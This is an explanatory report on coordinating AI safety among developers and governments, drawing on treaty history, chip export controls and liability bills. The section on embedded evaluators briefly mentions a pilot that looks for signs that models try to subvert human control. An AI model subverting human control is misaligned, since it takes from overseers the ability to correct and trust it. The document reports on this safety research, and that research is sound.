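Some companies have put their own escalator clauses in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

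Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer adopted this condition, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when a leader cuts its own safety most in Armstrong's model.

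There are good reasons for such clauses. If a danger can be avoided only when every developer acts, a company that keeps its safeguards alone cannot prevent it, and in the four-developer example that company still pays 10 million dollars. A company that could never relax its rules might also write weaker ones to begin with. If the clause requires a public announcement, governments and customers at least learn that a rival has lowered the standard.

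When developers' pledges depend on what their rivals do, one developer with weak safeguards can lead the others to weaken theirs. Suppose four developers have safeguards that rate 10, 9, 8 and 3. If each may drop to the level of its weakest rival, all four end up at 3, although only one was careless. A rule requiring the other three to stay at least one point above the weakest would stop them at 4.

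Mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose that each year, each of the four developers has a 5% chance of either dropping its safeguards or being wrongly judged by a rival to have done so. The chance that nothing triggers the clauses in five years is then only 36%. If the pledges were independent, one developer's failure would leave the other three pledges in place. Usually the company that benefits from relaxing its rules also decides whether the condition has been met, and it often knows little about what its rivals do in private. Requiring an outside body to confirm the trigger would reduce this problem, as would limiting how far a company could relax its rules.

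A commitment can also require a developer to pause because of a competitor's test result. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and its competitors should all pause related work until they have adequate precautions. A developer would then have less reason to hide a bad result, because reporting it would not give its rivals a lead. But it could gain by not looking for one, since a competitor's model might reach the same capability first and trigger the pause anyway.

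### Pacing the frontier

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. Their reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is also why conditional commitments are attractive.

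The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they signed as individuals and promised nothing about their companies' conduct. The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

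In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would require government help, partly because of antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

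The objection is correct, but it makes sense to put evaluators in place first. Conditional promises fail in a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can see who keeps them, and Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any later commitment on pace. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should work on voluntary standards while they wait for laws, and that permanent evaluators would help.

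OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and pledged to match the commitment (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

Anthropic began first. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave office space, computers and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to the access its own risk assessors have, to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

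OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots by METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. The team has "scoped" access, and OpenAI has agreed to let it explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

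Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic has not given full employee-like access either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

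For a joint slowdown, what evaluators are assigned to check matters as much as what they can access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four evaluators at OpenAI will study its models' alignment and the company's monitoring and tests. None of the listed tasks is to check a promise about the speed of development.

Anthropic acted alone at the end of November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if its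 rivals had to do the same. This is a rough measure of how much of its restraint depends on others, though a company may also ask for more than it expects Congress to pass.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. The answer would help show whether assurance about its rivals could ever be enough for Anthropic to accept a pause.

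Tech Trenches had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed down too, as one that "never has to be kept". It objects to the November measures because outsiders cannot check them. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. METR's team may be well placed to examine both points. Until it or another evaluator reports on them, a rival considering a similar delay can rely only on Anthropic's claim that it delayed its own run.

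## Penalties for staying outside

Under a conditional commitment, a developer that refuses to sign loses only the cooperation it might have had. A regime can also penalize staying outside, for example by stopping trade with non-members. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) gives two reasons for such rules in treaties on the ozone layer, hazardous waste and endangered species. The rules encourage more countries to join, and they stop outsiders from enjoying the environmental gains without making a similar effort.

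### How membership tips

In the earlier example, each of the ten parties can pay 10 for a precaution that is worth 3 to every party. Suppose joining obliges a party to take the precaution whatever the others do. Without a penalty, a party is always 7 better off outside. Now suppose each party also earns 2 from trade with each of the others, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. The table shows what one party gets.

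| Other parties already inside | It joins | It stays outside | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 18 | −25 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | −13 |
| 6 | 23 | 24 | −1 |
| 7 | 28 | 25 | 3 |
| 9 | 38 | 27 | 11 |

The penalty grows with membership because an outsider loses another trading partner each time somebody joins. The tipping point is seven members, after which the remaining three all do better by joining. Once everyone has joined, each party gets 38, compared with 18 if nobody joins, and would lose 11 by leaving. The members lose no trade because there are no outsiders left to shun.

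The hard part is getting started, because four founders would get only 8 each until others followed. A minimum-participation clause can protect them. If the agreement takes effect only when eight parties have signed, each of the eight gets 28 from the start and none gains by leaving. When parties differ in size, a few large economies that do most of the world's trade can reach the tipping point together.

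Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, makes the same distinction more generally. Benefits that members give one another speed up treaty formation, while benefits that reach outsiders delay it. A trade penalty adds to the benefits members give one another and offsets those that outsiders receive.

The penalty also has to be believable. Each member in the example loses 2 for every outsider it shuns, so the last outsider may expect the members to relent. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that more severe punishments are usually less credible. But suppose an outsider with no precautions to pay for would take business worth 3 from every member that kept trading with it. Each member would then gain 1 by imposing the ban, so the outsider would have good reason to expect it.

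Who carries out the punishment also matters. After the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost the case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, relied on offenders to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but, as Barrett points out, it could insist on a generous limit for that period or exceed its limit again.

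### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with a penalty on outsiders. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The treaty required ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it came into force in 1989. At first it required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

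The trade rules in *Article 4* (1987), published by the UN Environment Programme, widened in stages. Within a year, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. They then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. A third stage would have covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Experts judged this unfeasible, and members never adopted it.

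A non-member could escape the import bans if the members found that it was keeping the rules and had supplied data to show it, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than on whether it had signed. The current version of UNEP's *Article 4* also bans exports to non-members. It counts a country as a non-member for any chemical whose limits that country has not accepted, so a country can't join for the easy chemicals and still trade freely in the rest.

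Barrett reports that the members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because, as in the example, factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty if members had cut production while continuing to import. An import ban would therefore have protected the members' own industries as well as the ozone layer. The protocol also limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member cannot meet its target by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals abroad.

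Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them easier limits for ten years. In 1990, the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with another 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. India had resisted because it planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed 2.27 billion dollars to the fund.

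The fund might have cost much more. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis, argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position but did not use it. It also identifies the ten-year grace period as a source of instability.

CFC producers had a commercial reason to accept limits. They were best placed to develop and sell substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol created a market for those substitutes by phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

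The United States, France, Germany and Japan were among the first 46 countries to ratify, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 163 ratifications by 1997 and called the treaty's use of trade restrictions novel.

According to a scientific assessment quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the treaty has reduced levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere and allowed the ozone layer to start recovering. Ozone in the upper stratosphere has increased by 1–3% per decade since 2000. The encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that ozone will return to 1980 levels in about 2040 across much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that without the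 treaty the ozone layer would have collapsed by 2050, with 280 million additional cases of skin cancer. This estimate compares the treaty with unrestrained production, so it probably includes benefits from cuts that countries would have made anyway.

Universal membership did not end cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, though China had been a member since 1991. The emissions fell again after the discovery. A penalty on outsiders can't deter a member that breaks the rules in secret, and it may even bring in countries that join only to escape the penalty.

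### Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed?

Trade penalties are only one of several explanations. According to Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules, negotiators disagreed afterwards about what the penalties were for. Some thought the main aim was to increase membership, while others thought it was to stop factories from moving abroad and saw the extra members as a side effect.

A rival explanation is that the treaty required what most rich countries wanted to do anyway. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. In the ten-party example, this corresponds to a precaution that costs less than 3, which each party would take without a treaty. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. This explains the early members well, since the large producers ratified before any trade ban applied. It is weaker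 at explaining why countries with little CFC use and other priorities joined later.

For those countries, the effects of the fund and the trade ban are hard to separate, because the import ban began in January 1990 and the members agreed on the fund that June. The extra 80 million dollars set aside for China and India suggests that the negotiators did not expect the ban alone to bring them in. Both countries also had large domestic markets and could have produced CFCs for their own use. Small countries that depended on imports could not, so the ban probably influenced them more. Inside Climate News describes a tipping point, in which the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member until the rest had little choice but to join.

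*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) finds that the Montreal Protocol increased scientific research and inventions related to alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals, contrary to the common view that companies already had substitutes ready. If so, the treaty itself helped keep the cost of compliance low. Governments may therefore overestimate the cost of a safety regime if they assume that developers must comply using today's methods.

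Some evidence from later years suggests that trade affects participation. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) associates freer trade with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. But countries that open their markets may also be more willing to sign environmental agreements for other reasons.

The evidence suggests that self-interest created a core of large members, and that the trade ban and the fund then brought in most of the others. An AI regime that copied the trade ban without such a core would copy only the second of these steps.

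### Climate clubs

In his 2015 paper "Climate Clubs", the economist William Nordhaus asked whether a penalty could do for carbon dioxide what it may have done for CFCs. Members of his proposed club would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, however the goods were made.

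A uniform tariff differs from a border adjustment, which charges an imported good for the carbon released in making it. The EU began to impose such charges on importers in 2026. A border adjustment removes the advantage of producing in a country without a carbon price, but a country can still benefit from other countries' emission cuts without making its own. A uniform tariff is meant to outweigh that benefit too. For example, a country that exports goods worth 100 billion dollars a year to the club would lose up to about 3 billion from a 3% tariff. If its loss were close to that maximum and joining cost 2 billion, it would do better to join. A uniform tariff is also simpler, because nobody has to calculate the carbon released in making each product.

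Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested target prices of 12.50, 25, 50 and 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable outcome was almost no cooperation. At a target of 25 dollars, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At 100 dollars, even a 10% tariff left many outside. The penalty therefore has to grow with the demands of the regime.

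Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He recognised that his tariffs would conflict with trade law, which generally requires WTO members to treat one another's goods equally, so he proposed amending the law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. The countries facing the tariffs would have to agree to that amendment, or at least not block it. Russia filed a WTO complaint in 2025 over the EU's border charge, even though that charge is narrower than Nordhaus's tariffs.

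Barrett had raised similar objections to trade penalties in climate treaties seven years earlier. He asked who should decide what a country owes and how severely to punish it, and warned that countries might start a trade war over a penalty they thought unfair. He also expected members to weaken the rules so that the penalties never fell on them. In the tariff example, a government could avoid the 3 billion dollar loss by joining or by persuading the club to lower its carbon price, and the second might be easier.

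### When companies want their government to join

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a penalty on a country can lead its companies to advocate membership. The convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also bars members from selling non-members the most dangerous chemicals that could go into weapons. From April 2000, members also had to stop trading with non-members in a second group of chemicals, which includes ingredients of both nerve agents and ordinary products such as inks and plastics.

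The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but by early 1997 the Senate had not approved ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most of the American industry, told senators that staying outside would put up to $600 million of exports a year at risk. It had already helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

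The industry estimated that the amount at stake was only about 1% of its exports, which were some $60 billion a year. The companies may have been as worried about appearing to oppose a ban on poison gas. President Clinton also made concessions to Republican opponents, and Bob Dole, whom he had beaten in the 1996 election, endorsed the convention the day before the vote. The trade rules were one influence among several, but they led the industry facing the inspections to ask for ratification.

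The penalty has not persuaded every country to join. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Losing some chemical imports matters little to a government that sees chemical weapons as part of its defence or as a bargaining counter.

AI developers may be less helpful than chemical companies in getting governments to join. Few chemical companies wanted to make weapons, so the ban barely affected their business and the trade rules could easily be enough to win their support. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the developers' main business. In a post defending a proposed treaty, the Technical Governance Team at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects companies in non-member countries to lobby against joining because they could make huge profits by going further than members allow. Chipmakers might be more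 useful allies. A company that could sell freely to members but not to outsiders would want its customers' governments to join, though it would also want the conditions to be easy to meet.

### Chips, cloud computing and markets

Control of chips, cloud computing and large markets can do for AI what the trade ban did for CFCs only if four conditions hold. A few countries must control something that frontier developers need, and they must be able to keep it from outsiders long enough to matter. Outsiders who lose access must respond by joining instead of retaliating. The countries in control must also want a safety regime and make access depend on joining it.

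*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed version of this approach, a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little less than some leading models used in mid-2025. Members would keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility.

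Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to anyone else. Selling the machines that make chips, even to a member, would need the consent of every country on the treaty's executive council, because a country could otherwise join, build up its factories and leave. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres under supervision and use AI models over the internet, but the coalition could withdraw both kinds of access. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add import bans on AI services from non-member countries, so that their developers could not undercut more careful rivals.

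The harshest measures apply to any country that seems to be building superintelligence, whether or not it is a member. They start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This discourages leaving but could also discourage joining, since a country that never joins keeps the chips it already has.

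The supply of AI chips is concentrated enough to make the approach plausible. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the processors' finest details, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would lose value each year. Taiwan complicates the approach because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

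This concentration may not last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, and a ban gives its government and companies more reason to invest in it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers China's progress slow and thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make the best chips if China, the United States and their close allies were all members. But that leverage wouldn't apply to China or the United States, where nearly all frontier developers are based, and a coalition without China would have much less of it.

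Outsiders may also learn to manage with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on more efficient methods as well as hardware, but outsiders would be free to continue that research. The chips an AI coalition withheld could quickly become less important, unlike what the Montreal Protocol's members withheld.

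If Europe or the United States required membership for market access, a developer that depends on sales there would lose a great deal by staying outside the regime. But China could not use this threat against OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their models there. An import ban would also have little effect on open-weight models, because people can get them without buying them.

In the earlier race between two developers, the penalty needed to make care the better choice depends on what the rival does. At a disaster risk of 0.2, a developer with a careful rival expects 64 from cutting corners and 50 from being careful, so the penalty would have to exceed 22% of its expected earnings. If the rival is cutting corners, the developer expects 32 from doing the same and 16 from being careful, so the penalty would have to exceed half. A penalty of a third would turn the dilemma into an assurance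 game, in which care is the better choice only if the rival is also careful.

Penalties could also make rivals less willing to cooperate. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Within two weeks, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and magnets. The two sides suspended both measures in November, having shown that they could hurt each other but without agreeing on any safety rules. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how countries deal with dangerous outsiders, but they concede that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea, which kept its nuclear weapons.

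Smaller countries might also object to a treaty whose executive council initially consisted of two states. Barrett recounts that when Britain took climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that so few would decide. The draft treaty allows for more council members and relies on the two powers' influence to win over other countries.

### What chip controls are for

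The existing controls are a test of whether the countries with leverage want to use it for safety. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the American government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for the developer Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

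The controls have also had loopholes. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, and the Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule to address this until 16 November 2026. A week later, it blacklisted seven companies in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. An AI coalition would have to watch for similar intermediaries in every country that stayed outside.

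Allied governments are also organising around the supply chain. The San Francisco Declaration had ten initial signatories, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands was expected to follow, according to the Turkish news site Anews. These countries hold many parts of the chain. But the declaration's stated aims are secure supplies and less dependence on unreliable sources, and the Anews report mentions no safety standard that a country or its developers must meet to belong.

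A penalty can persuade a developer to join a safety regime only if joining ends the penalty. DeepSeek or Alibaba could adopt every precaution in the Paris Call and gain no better access to American chips, because the restrictions depend on nationality and military ties. Members of Congress are considering tighter restrictions. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A permanent ban might slow Chinese developers down, but the United States could no longer offer them those chips in return for accepting safety rules.

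## Rewards for joining

Unlike a penalty, which makes staying outside a regime worse, a reward makes joining better. One kind of reward is a side payment, which is money or its equivalent that a party receives for joining, such as the grants from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Club goods can also serve as rewards, as can safe harbours, which give legal protection to those who meet stated conditions.

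In the participation condition, *V* − *C* − *qF* > 0, a side payment that reimburses members lowers *C*, the cost of keeping the rules. A club good raises *V*, the value of membership. A safe harbour also raises *V*, by the damages a member no longer expects to pay in court.

Rewards can make a regime worth joining when inspections would otherwise put developers off. In the example where inspectors exposed secrets worth 25 million dollars, a reward of 30 million would raise the highest penalty that honest developers accept from 50 million to 550 million, well above the 102 million needed to deter cheats. The 30 million would count towards that 102 million if the regime took the reward back from anyone it punished, but a reward that members kept whatever they did wouldn't itself deter cheating.

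A reward can also be wasted or do harm. If four developers each receive 30 million and three would have joined without a reward, the regime spends 120 million to gain one member. Some developers may use the credential or legal protection as cover without becoming any safer. Rewards of money, technology or computing power may also help recipients race their competitors.

### Paying hunters to stay ashore

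In 1911, the few islands where northern fur seals breed belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the seals at sea, which was wasteful because many dead seals sank and many others were mothers whose pups then starved on shore. Hunters on land could choose young males that the herd could spare. An arbitration in 1893 had restricted American and Canadian ships, but it did not bind Japan, whose ships took up the hunt.

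In the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911, the three countries that owned the seals' breeding islands (the United States, Russia and Japan) agreed with Britain, acting for Canada, to ban commercial hunting at sea and share the skins taken on land.

| Where the seals were killed | Owner's share | Other parties' shares |
|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Russian islands | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
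| Japanese island | 70% | United States 10%, Canada 10%, Russia 10% |

The United States also advanced Britain and Japan 200,000 dollars each against future skins.

Some invented figures show why the bargain held. Suppose the American herd yields 100 a year if nobody hunts at sea. If everyone does, the United States gets 20 and Canada and Japan get 8 each. Under the convention they get 70, 15 and 15, so all three gain. Japan might make 25 by hunting at sea while the others kept their promise. But Canada would then have had little reason to spare seals for Japanese ships to catch, and after the first fifteen years any party could end the convention for everyone with a year's notice. Japan could therefore expect to fall from 15 to 8 if it left.

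The parties also refused to import skins taken at sea, which made it harder for outsiders to replace the hunters who had stopped. The American herd grew from about 200,000 in 1912 to more than a million in the 1930s, according to official estimates. The convention wasn't the only cause, because the United States also suspended commercial killing on its islands for five years. Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals were damaging its fisheries, and the convention ended the following year.

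The convention avoided all three problems. Canada and Japan would not have stopped without payment, since hunting at sea was profitable. Ships hunting at sea were fairly easy to spot, so a country could not easily join and keep hunting in secret. The payment was a share of the land catch, so the recipients had a reason to want a larger herd. Money paid to an AI developer for delaying a model would have no such effect, and the developer could spend it on chips.

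### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers technology instead of money. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members to help if they can.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially acknowledge its own. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either. The treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology was probably not decisive for most members, because only about thirty countries operate nuclear power stations. Many states had no plans for a bomb and wanted their neighbours to give up the option too. The reward for joining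 became somewhat weaker in 2008, when the main supplier countries exempted India from their restrictions on nuclear trade although it remained outside the treaty.

Some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seem to have wanted its benefits without its restraints. North Korea joined in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. The reactors never arrived, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

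Whether peaceful assistance has helped countries to build weapons is disputed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes before the treaty existed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later found a similar link for technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The causation may partly run the other way, since a government considering a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help.

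In 2017, Nicholas Miller reached the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. They had more technical ability, but other governments watched them more closely, and they had more to lose from sanctions. These findings are compatible, because assistance can make a bomb easier to build while also giving suppliers a way to punish any country that tries.

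The form of the reward therefore matters, because some rewards can't be withdrawn. A supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel, but engineers keep what they have learned. Similarly, an AI regime could cut off a member's access to rented computing power, but the member could keep using a better training method it had learned.

### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

The value of a safe harbour to a developer depends on the lawsuits it prevents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, argues that frontier developers face almost none of the accountability that applies to far less dangerous activities. If so, a developer has little to gain from legal protection. Strict liability would make a safe harbour more attractive, because a developer could then have to pay for harm even if it had been careful.

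California's SB 813 originally offered AI developers generous legal protection. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, its developer and any company using it could have used the certificate as a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

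The committee also predicted that certified developers would treat safety as a box-ticking exercise, since they would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify as certifiers.

Immunity can also attract the wrong members. Suppose certification costs 10 million dollars, a careful developer expects to pay 5 million in damages without it, and a careless one expects to pay 40 million. With full immunity, only the careless developer gains by joining. A strict certifier could prevent this by making the careless developer fix its model first, but a lenient one would relieve it of 40 million in damages and leave the injured people to bear the loss.

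The sponsors gradually gave up the protection. In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The bill did not pass that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring back a version with a different legal protection. By June 2026, the proposal would have set an "advanced safety standard" for models that went well beyond the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

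The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the presumption nor the advanced standard, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for recognising auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use these organizations, but those that do may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

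The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), offers very little to a developer that volunteers. If somebody sues the developer over harm from its AI, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Lawyers for consumers argued in 2025 that courts could consider such evidence without a new law. The law also requires the agency to state that it does not endorse any AI model, and does not keep a damaging audit report out of court. A developer might still volunteer to reassure its customers or to prepare for compulsory audits.

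The law therefore avoids most of the dangers of a safe harbour by offering hardly any protection. The original offer may not have worked better. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill even when it promised near-total immunity, objecting to its vague criteria and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying organisations, though trade groups do not speak for every developer.

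Other bills have offered developers larger rewards for doing less. The federal RISE Act of 2025 would give developers conditional immunity for their products' errors, according to Congress.wiki. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements, so one that had already signed the EU's Code of Practice might receive the protection without taking any new precautions.

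OpenAI backed the Illinois bill while Anthropic took a different position, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The lawyer Elena Gurevich warned that the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". That risk seems real, because publishing a protocol costs much less than paying damages for a disaster.

Congress could also make audits compulsory, which would remove the need for a reward. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require a yearly outside audit of any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need assessments by licensed organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill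 was still in committee in September and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

### Tax credits, government contracts and prestige

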